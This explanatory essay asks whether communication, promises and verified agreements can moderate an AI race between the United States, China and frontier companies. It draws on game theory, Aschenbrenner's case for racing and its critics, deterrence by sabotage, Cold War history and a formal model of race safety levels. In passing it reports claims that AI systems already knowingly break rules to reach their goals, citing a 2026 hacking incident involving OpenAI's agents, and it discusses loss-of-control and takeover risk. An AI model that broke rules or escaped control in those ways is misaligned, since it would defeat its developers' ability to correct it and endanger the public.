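# Whether communication and agreements can moderate an AI arms race between states and companies

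## The race and what an agreement could change

In an AI race, each developer or state speeds up its work because it fears that a rival will reach advanced AI first. The main competitors among states are the United States and China. The companies competing are mainly the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in the United States, and Alibaba and others in China.

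The companies want customers, investors, researchers and the computing power to train and run AI models. The governments want economic growth and military strength. Some people in both contests also expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, and believe that the first country to build it could dominate the rest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Whether China sees itself as being in such a race is disputed.

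Building a powerful AI system without regard for safety takes less time than building a safe one, so a developer that fears losing the race has a reason to skip precautions. Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race between states: the rival may win anyway, the contest may set off a war, or people may lose control of the AI, so that it acts against its developers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct it. Loss of control would harm the rival as well as the developer, which gives even hostile parties a reason to talk.

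### Companies and states race under different rules

A national government can remove the advantage of skipping safety tests by requiring every developer on its territory to run the same ones, but no authority can impose such a requirement on the United States and China. The race between companies and the race between states are linked, because a government that fears a foreign rival is less willing to regulate its own companies. Critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite that fear.

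Antitrust law also restricts what companies may say to each other. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), a survey of what costless, non-binding communication can achieve, describes one firm proposing to another that both cut output. Even though the proposal isn't binding, it may help the firms share monopoly profits, and antitrust law discourages such talk between competitors. An agreement among AI companies to slow down has much the same form, whatever its motive. Antitrust law does not apply to governments negotiating with each other.

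A company keeps its methods secret to protect its revenue, while a state may fear that disclosing them would show an enemy where to strike. States can also use force. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state expecting its rival to gain a decisive military advantage might attack data centres and chip factories before the rival finished. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war with another over apparently harmless research, but they do not rule it out if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. A company that falls behind may go bankrupt, but a state may think its independence is at risk, so it will want much better assurance than a company would before it holds back.

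### The security dilemma

Two states can end up in an arms race even if neither wants to attack. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own, Britain saw it as a threat.

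Misunderstanding makes this worse. A government that thinks its defensive purpose is obvious will take the other side's reaction as proof of aggression. For example, a government might seek a lead in AI to have time for safety work, but its rival sees only the lead and has to consider how else it could be used.

### Two games

Game theorists distinguish two situations that look alike from outside. In the tables below, two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race. A's payoff comes first, then B's, and higher is better. The numbers come from Farrell and Rabin's examples about workplace effort and hunting. Only their order and relative size matter.

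Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| A races | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Trust dilemma, also called the stag hunt:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whether B holds back (8 instead of 7) or races (6 instead of 5). The same is true for B, so both race and get 6 each, when they could have had 7 each by holding back. If A promises to hold back, it has no reason to keep the promise, and it would want B to believe the promise even while planning to break it. B would gain by racing even if it believed A, so talk alone changes nothing in this game.

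In the trust dilemma, A's best choice depends on B's. If B holds back, A prefers to hold back as well, because that earns it 9 instead of 8. A has reason to race only if it doubts that B will hold back, since holding back alone earns nothing. Promises can therefore work, because if A promises to hold back and thinks B believes it, A will want to keep the promise.

The game theorist Robert Aumann, whom Farrell and Rabin cite, argued that B learns nothing from A's promise to hold back. Even if A secretly intends to race, it wants B to hold back, because A then earns 8 instead of 7. A would therefore make the same promise whether or not it was honest. Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to help the players coordinate.

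*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models how uncertainty about a rival can lead to an arms race. Each government knows how much it wants weapons but not how much its rival does, and a very small share of governments would arm no matter what. The most nervous of the others arm as a precaution against that small share. Slightly less nervous governments then arm because they expect the most nervous to, and so on. Under some conditions an arms race becomes certain, although nearly every government would have preferred none.

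Baliga and Sjöström then let each government send a hawkish or dovish message, with no direct consequences, before it decides whether to arm. If governments that always arm are rare enough, the chance of an arms race can fall almost to zero. The messages carry information because governments want different things from the exchange. The very peaceful and the very aggressive both send the dovish message, since they mainly want the other side unarmed. Governments in between, which mainly want to match the rival, send the hawkish one. This makes the rival more likely to arm but removes the uncertainty. Messages won't necessarily reduce the chance of a race, because the model always has another outcome in which everyone ignores them. If moving first brings a large advantage, the true game is probably a prisoner's dilemma, and the result no longer applies.

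Whether A should hold back depends on the probability, *p*, that it assigns to B holding back too. In the trust dilemma above, holding back earns A 9*p* on average, while racing earns 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or 7 + *p*. Holding back is better only if *p* exceeds 7/8, about 88 percent. Katzke and Futerman, who consider a race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, assign payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a mutual race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone (the only reading of their table that fits their argument). With these payoffs the threshold is 1/9, about 11 percent. Nobody has measured either set of payoffs, but the comparison shows that the worse a race looks next to restraint, the less certain each side has to be that the other will hold back. This explains why people who think a race would be disastrous are also more hopeful about agreements.

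The AI race therefore resembles different games depending on what the players believe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can pause or race towards superintelligence, with racing carrying a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both states think a loss of control would be bad enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. If they fear the rival's victory more, both race, and the temptation to do so is greatest when they are nearly level. The trust dilemma applies in a region between these two cases. In a fourth case, the leader pauses and the state behind it keeps racing, hoping to overtake. Evidence about the danger could thus change which game two governments are playing, which a promise alone cannot do.

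Two-by-two tables leave out a great deal, including third countries, domestic politics and partial restraint. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that both games are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. The games are useful here for the narrower purpose of checking what a promise would have to change.

### Ways out of the prisoner's dilemma

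If the same rivals meet repeatedly, each can hold back until the other races and then race in every later round. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who races first gains 1 point once (8 instead of 7) and loses 1 point in each later round (6 instead of 7). Racing first therefore does not raise a player's expected total if the chance of another round is always at least 50%. Jervis observed that repetition makes the prisoner's dilemma resemble the stag hunt, so talk regains some use because the players can tell each other what they will punish.

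Reciprocity depends on each side noticing when the other defects and having a later round in which to respond. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, listed the ability to tell cooperation from defection among the conditions that affect cooperation. Companies that release new models every few months have many occasions to respond to each other. But if the first state to build superintelligence gained lasting dominance, its rival would have no later round in which to retaliate. Jervis's suggestion to split one large bargain into many small ones helps only while no single step is decisive.

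The other way out is an outside authority that changes the payoffs. Suppose a government takes 2 points from any company that races. If its rival holds back, a company then earns 6 by racing and 7 by holding back. If its rival races, it earns 4 by racing and 5 by holding back. Each company does best to hold back whatever the other does, so neither needs to trust the other. States have no such authority above them, which is why Baliga and Sjöström class arms treaties without an enforcer as pure cheap talk. A state can stake its reputation on a treaty, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment of this kind would outweigh a threat to the state's survival.

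### Four kinds of cooperation

People use "cooperation" for several activities that address different causes of risk. One is exchanging warnings, for example through an incident channel that two governments keep open to tell each other about serious AI accidents or misuse. Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures. They reduce misperception without limiting what either side may build. When Khrushchev offered to withdraw Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962, he also assured Kennedy that the Soviet Union knew it could not successfully attack the United States, so that Kennedy would see no need to strike first. But warnings cannot prevent every misperception. Baliga and Sjöström note that cheap talk cannot solve the problem when the danger comes from faulty sensors that raise false alarms.

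Sharing safety knowledge can prevent accidents that happen because a developer does not know a method its rival has already found. Rendall and colleagues cite a Cold War precedent in which the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. States have unusually good incentives to share such knowledge, since no state gains when its rival loses control of a dangerous system. But a developer in a hurry may know the safe method and still skip it because it is slow.

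A promise of restraint is meant to ease the fear of being overtaken. If the rivals are in a trust dilemma, a believable promise may be enough. But it can be hard to know whom to believe, as Baliga and Sjöström's examples from naval history show. Germany responded hawkishly to Churchill's proposal of a "naval holiday" for 1913, and battleship building continued. In 1935 Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35 percent of Britain's, and the British decided that trusting Hitler was worth the risk, but he had no intention of respecting the treaties he signed.

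Checked limits are meant to deal with cheating. They combine arms control, in which the parties accept restrictions on what they may build, test, hold or use, with verification, which lets each party see that the other complies. Inspection lets a state hold back without relying on its rival's word, though it does not alter the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman cite work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. Jervis also pointed out that even a perfect inspection system would not guarantee a rival's intentions in later years.

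### Why "arms race" is a disputed label

Scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole because most AI is a commercial technology with many uses, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review. They accept, however, that the competition could include an arms race in military applications. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats military AI as a separate arms race, and its examples include a drone swarm that Israel used in combat in 2021. The choice of words has political effects because the arms race story is a central argument for limiting regulation in the United States, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents.

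A limit on AI in general would also cover civilian uses such as medicine and office software, whereas a limit on warheads does not affect the civilian economy. Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because inspectors could hardly tell military from civilian systems. They think a project to build superintelligence would be easier to identify, at least while it needs the very largest data centres.

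### What would count as evidence

A meeting or a signature shows only that the parties talked. Evidence that communication reduced risk would have to show a change in conduct, such as a test a developer ran, a release it delayed or a weapon a state did not build. It would also have to give some reason to think the party would have acted differently without the exchange. Experiments can provide such a reason by letting some pairs of players talk and keeping others silent, but history rarely does.

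Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, observe that none of the Cold War's proxy wars grew into a war between the great powers. They credit communication between the two sides, but also decision times measured in hours, patrons' loose control over their proxies, and nuclear red lines that both sides recognised. Because these factors were all present together, we cannot tell from the outcome alone how much communication contributed.

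Records of particular decisions can show more, such as a commander standing down after a call or a government changing its plans after an inspection. For promises of restraint, the most informative cases are those in which a party kept its word even though it could have gained by cheating and had a fair chance of going undetected.

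## The argument for racing and the replies to it

Some people think the United States should try to win the AI race instead of slowing it down. They expect the winner to dominate every other country, so they fear an agreement with China would give up a lead the United States could never recover. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a widely read version of this argument in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*.

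### The case for racing

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, completing decades of military research in a few years. He uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate the advantage this would give. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis died and Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks.

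He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. Nuclear weapons would not protect the loser, because better sensors could find its submarines, tiny drones could sabotage its missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. Even a few months might be enough if AI systems took over AI research and rapidly improved themselves, which is called an intelligence explosion.

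Aschenbrenner also argues that an authoritarian winner would be far worse than a democratic one. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who could turn against them, but robots programmed to obey one leader would never rebel, so a dictatorship that had them might last forever. He says he favours democracy because he doesn't know which values are right, and a free society can correct its mistakes.

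The last part of Aschenbrenner's argument concerns safety. He accepts that superintelligence may be hard to control, and that its developers might need to stop for six months at a critical moment. A country could do that and stay ahead if its lead were two years, but not if it were two months. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would have it offer to share the peaceful benefits with China and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for China accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

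Aschenbrenner calls a treaty before that point "fanciful". When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals at the end of the Cold War, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could have gained much by secretly building a few more. He compares a ban on superintelligence to cutting arsenals to almost nothing, when even a small secret programme could overtake everyone. He expects both sides to cheat, partly from ambition and partly from fear that the other will. In effect, he thinks each country would gain so much by racing alone that the two are in a prisoner's dilemma.

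The argument for racing assumes that China is racing too, or soon will be. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the Chinese government had not yet recognized the importance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as people at all kinds of mental work. He expected it to do so as AI improved. He argued that China could already make adequate chips and had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He also argued that China could steal American research because the companies' security was so poor.

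### What American policy took from the argument

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". According to *The Myth of the AI Race* in Foreign Affairs, the plan assumed that the country that dominates AI will gain overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages. In September 2026, Trump insisted that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead.

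But the administration has often defined winning as gaining market share. *How Silicon Valley Sold Washington an AI Race* (2026), an article in the online publication Transformer, quotes David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, defining victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent. Selling chips to China can increase American market share, but it also helps China in a race to build superintelligence first.

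The administration let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips to China, which angered national security experts, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). It later permitted some exports of the more powerful H200. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* compares Aschenbrenner's forecasts with later events and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. The looser export controls were one departure from the security response Aschenbrenner had expected.

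A government that is competing for customers can accept a safety agreement more easily than one that expects the loser to be at the winner's mercy. However, the administration's public statements do not always make clear which contest it means. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in spring 2026 that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Chinese officials could read that as being about technical rules or as a claim to supremacy.

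### What follows if the winner would dominate

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but they ask how the United States could build it first without a war. If China could steal the American project's research, the United States would lose its lead. Security good enough to prevent theft would give China more reason to attack.

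China might not attack if it didn't understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. China might also fail to notice how close the Americans were, though Katzke and Futerman consider this unlikely because a project of that size would show up in energy use, construction and supply chains. Finally, China might hold off because it still expected to win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no spare time for safety.

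This is a strong objection to using a lead to work on safety, because the long lead that Aschenbrenner wants is also the one most likely to provoke an attack. He anticipated this problem and meant his offer to China partly to prevent desperate sabotage. But the offer relies on a promise that the United States could break with few consequences once it had superintelligence, and China would know this before deciding whether to accept.

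Rendall and colleagues also doubt the plan would work. Aschenbrenner assumes China would neither start a preventive war nor refuse the terms, and that an American government would want a safety regime once it had won. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be aligned, meaning it would act as its developers intend. An American victory is not guaranteed either. A country that provokes a race to stay ahead may end up behind a rival that would otherwise have moved more slowly.

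Their second danger, war, could start without a deliberate decision to destroy the other side's AI programme. As armies automate, commanders have less time to think in a crisis. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side could overestimate its own strength and expect to win. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, where the United States and China could already end up fighting. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that American technology controls may lead a cornered China to look for leverage there.

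The third danger, loss of control, grows with the advantage racers hope to gain. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to defeat any army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. To give that country a decisive advantage, the AI would probably have to improve too quickly for rivals to catch up, which would leave very little time to learn to control it. Rendall and colleagues say that AI systems already knowingly break rules to achieve their goals, and cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face.

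Katzke and Futerman also question whether an American victory would preserve democracy. They argue that the company, project leader or security agency in charge of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, which would make a coup much easier. A supporter of racing can reply that a risk of dictatorship in Washington is better than near-certain dictatorship under Beijing. Katzke and Futerman's argument makes winning less attractive, but it does not show that losing would be as bad.

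Even someone who takes loss of control seriously may therefore choose to race. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so racing looks safer. Holding back would become safer only if an agreement could reduce the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to less than 10 percent.

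### Whether the winner would dominate

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, challenge the premise that Katzke and Futerman accept. The most advanced AI may be able to overwhelm a country that is far behind without giving much advantage over one that is slightly behind. Large leads are also hard to keep, because a competitor can train its own model on the answers of a better one, or steal the better one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level would stop the best-resourced state hackers.

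Other writers agree that a lead may not last. A Lawfare article argues that AI knowledge is "leaky" and that military AI has no finish line, because states keep accumulating dangerous capabilities. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks nuclear powers could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

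The best reply from advocates of racing is that an intelligence explosion is possible. If each generation of AI quickly builds the next, a small lead could become a huge one before rivals had time to copy the leader's advances. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in the crucial role that AI coding agents play in AI development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that an intelligence explosion would also make a loss of control more likely, in which case no country would dominate. This risk makes victory less likely, but a government confident in its engineers might still take the chance.

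Racers also argue that slowing AI down would slow safety research, because researchers need advanced models to study and can use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this argument has some merit. But much safety research consists of tests that tell a developer when to stop, and these tests don't much help a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to work with each generation. And better models won't do much to speed up legislation or a settlement between the United States and China.

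Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their case by changing the payoffs in a game between two countries. The table shows one country's payoff in each situation.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| A lead may not be decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
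| Deterrence and cooperation can work | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma and the bottom row is a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the numbers matters. Even so, their case depends heavily on the final step, to the bottom row, because in every row above it racing is at least as good as holding back, whatever the other country does. Making a race more dangerous gives both countries a reason to want an agreement, but it doesn't give either one a reason to stop alone.

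With the numbers in the bottom row, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless. They think no country is ever in that situation, partly because holding back makes the rival less likely to race.

Aschenbrenner would object that a secret programme could still break the agreement. Hiding such a programme would be hard while it needs data centres large enough for satellites to spot, but Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms may let developers do the same work with fewer chips.

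### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a third course in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Transformer reports that less than two months earlier, Wang had published a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

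In the paper, however, Wang and his co-authors recommend deterrence over an all-out race. They argue that a state approaching superintelligence would alarm its rivals enough that they would stop it. The rivals could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If all the major powers understood this, none would try to build superintelligence. The three authors call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

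Such a system would not need a treaty, but it would need communication, because a threat deters only governments that understand it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the system works only if each government already believes that its project would come under attack for going too far, and has some idea of how far is too far.

Violations would also be hard to detect. Better algorithms and chips can make AI more powerful without a single project that a rival could observe, and a government might disguise any project it did have. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scenario in which a state fires missiles at a rival's data centre because it wrongly believes the rival is training a dangerous system there. They expect that advancing AI beyond today's level will eventually no longer require large data centres, so deterrence could delay superintelligence but probably not prevent it.

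Threats of force may also fail against states with nuclear weapons. If AI developers learn to keep out hackers and saboteurs, missiles may be the only way left to stop them. A threat to bomb data centres in the United States or China might not be believable, and carrying it out could start a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction and so refuse to risk a war to stop it. But Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

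Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence, because a race could also lead to nuclear war. A few years of delay might give governments time to negotiate, although threats of sabotage could make them too hostile to try. The proposal is most useful as a warning to racers, since it shows that a rival that cannot catch up still has other ways to respond.

### Whether China is racing

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI governance, concluded that the story of a Chinese drive for superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Writing in The Wire China (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project and reported that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent. The Chinese government wanted companies to adopt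 AI so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports.

*When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, April 2026) describes how American technology companies cited the race when asking for government contracts and lighter regulation. A Transformer article based on this research reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

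Transformer also compares the American account of the race with China's plans and spending. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and the government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project. China's Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

Some evidence suggests that China is racing. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI, and the five-year plan that China released in March 2026 includes a promise to "explore development paths" for it. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

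China's apparent restraint may also partly reflect limited resources. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on enormous models makes little sense for developers with fewer advanced chips and less money. With more chips, they might choose differently. Public documents also would not reveal a secret programme, although one large enough to produce superintelligence would be hard to hide.

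The evidence from 2025 and early 2026 therefore suggests that China was not racing to superintelligence then, but it doesn't show what China will do next. It does not refute Aschenbrenner's prediction that China would start racing once AI became powerful enough. The sources are also less independent than they appear. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote much of this research, and his co-authors include Transformer's editor. Rendall and colleagues rely on his work, as do Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum.

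If China isn't racing, American talk of a race could persuade it to start. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. The anecdote shows that language meant for American voters also reaches people in China, but not that the plan changed Chinese policy.

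### Two overestimated rivals

The United States has raced against exaggerated threats before. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous winter. But in early 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the research stayed small. Germany spent about 8 million Reichsmarks on it, or roughly $2 million, while the United States spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project.

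In 1942, American scientists considered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. They went ahead after calculating that the danger was negligible. The scientists did not know that the German army had already given up on the bomb.

In November 1944 an American intelligence team found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project around that time because the original reason for it, fear of a German bomb, had gone. Almost everyone else stayed, and the war with Japan and the project's own momentum were enough to keep it going. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and used two against Japan in August.

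After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy, campaigning for president in 1960, said there was a missile gap in the Soviet Union's favor. In June 1961, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By September, they had used satellite photographs to cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four, and the United States had more.

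The Kennedy administration nevertheless continued a build-up that produced 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, its defense secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known what the Soviet Union was planning. He also thought the American build-up had helped cause the Soviet one that followed.

Governments also sometimes underestimate their rivals. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one the following month. Spies in the Manhattan Project had helped it catch up. A government that dismissed every warning about China because fears of a missile gap were wrong could make the same mistake.

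Talk did little to correct the American errors. Nobody could have trusted a German assurance in 1942, and Khrushchev's boasts made the missile gap look larger. Captured papers and satellite photographs were much more informative, but they arrived after the United States had committed to building the weapons. Photographs would also be less useful in an AI race, because they can show the size of a data centre but not what its models can do.

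## A formal model of how much rivals should know

Ignorance about a rival fed the missile gap, but in the best-known formal model of an AI race, knowing more about rivals can make a disaster more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful several teams competing to build the first powerful AI would be, depending on what each team knew. The three wrote the report at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

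### How the teams compete

In the model, *n* teams race to build AI. Each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ. Each chooses a safety level *s* between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.4. It beats a team with a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.3, which scores 0.3, and its AI has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster.

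A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Even without hatred, a government has high enmity if it expects the winner to dominate everyone else, as Aschenbrenner does, because losing would be so bad for it.

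The size of μ determines how much capability matters compared with precautions. If μ is small, the teams are nearly equal in capability and the one that skips the most precautions wins. If μ is large, skipping precautions gains a team very little.

Each team wants to win but also to avoid a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues find the Nash equilibrium for three situations that differ in what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team could do better by changing only its own choice. In all three situations, the formula for *s* applies only up to 1, because 1 means complete safety.

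### Deriving the safety levels

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The teams are then in identical positions, so they all choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the extra chance of winning raises its expected payoff by *se*ε/μ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*ne*). With two teams, μ = 1 and an enmity of 0.8, both choose a safety level of 0.625, and the chance of disaster is 37.5 percent.

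Suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability *c* beats all its rivals with probability (*c*/μ)^(*n*−1). In equilibrium, safety is proportional to capability, so *s* = *kc* for some constant *k*. The scores are then (1 − *k*)*c*, which are closer together than the capabilities. Cutting safety by ε therefore moves a team past as many rivals as gaining ε/(1 − *k*) in capability would. Balancing the gain against the loss as before gives *ke*(*n* − 1) = 1 − *k*, so *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)). In the example, *s* = *c*/1.8. The more capable of the two teams wins, and its capability averages 2/3, so its average safety is about 0.37 and the chance of disaster is 63.0 percent.

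If everyone knows every capability, only the top two teams matter. Suppose the leader has an advantage of Δ and chooses safety level *s*. The second team can overtake it only by setting its own safety more than Δ lower, so winning is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore stays behind as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, and the leader chooses exactly that level. For example, if the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.5 and *e* is 0.8, the leader chooses 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The second team could win only with a safety level below 0.1, so winning would be worth less to it than the leader's win, which is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Averaged over every possible pair of teams, the chance of disaster is 58.7 percent.

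The table shows the chance of disaster in this example and in three variations on it.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, *e* = 0.8 | 37.5% | 63.0% | 58.7% |
| Capability matters more (μ = 2) | 0% | 27.0% | 34.7% |
| Less enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| Five teams | 75.0% | 80.2% | 79.2% |

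### Why knowing more can raise the risk

A team that doesn't know its own capability chooses a safety level for the average case. When teams do know their capabilities, a weak team has little to lose by dropping proper precautions, because it would rarely win with them. Strong teams then have to drop some precautions too to stay ahead. In the example, even a team with the highest possible capability chooses a safety level of 0.556, less than the 0.625 it would have chosen without knowing its capability.

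Making all capabilities public helps when one team is far ahead and does harm when two are nearly level. A leader with a capability of 0.9 that knows only its own capability always chooses a safety level of 0.5. If it learns that its rival is at 0.8, it lowers its safety level to 0.125, and a disaster becomes very likely. If it learns that its rival is at 0.1, it can be completely safe.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues support a weaker claim than their abstract, which says that the danger increases the more the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. Total ignorance is never worse than secrecy, where each team knows only its own capability, or disclosure, where everyone knows all of them. But in the main example, disclosure is safer than secrecy. With two teams and an enmity of 0.8, secrecy becomes safer than disclosure only when μ is above about 1.54. Under secrecy,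 a reckless winner is likely only if all the teams are weak, which becomes rare very quickly as μ grows. Under disclosure, it takes only two closely matched teams at the top, which becomes rare more slowly. Armstrong and colleagues explain this later in the report, and suggest encouraging teams to share more when μ and enmity are low and to keep their knowledge private when either is high.

A government also could not arrange total ignorance. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to it, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which methods would work. Today a frontier developer can test its own models and try the ones its rivals have released. Its choice is whether to reveal what it has not released. In the formal model, whether it should do so depends on numbers nobody has measured.

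### Enmity and the number of teams

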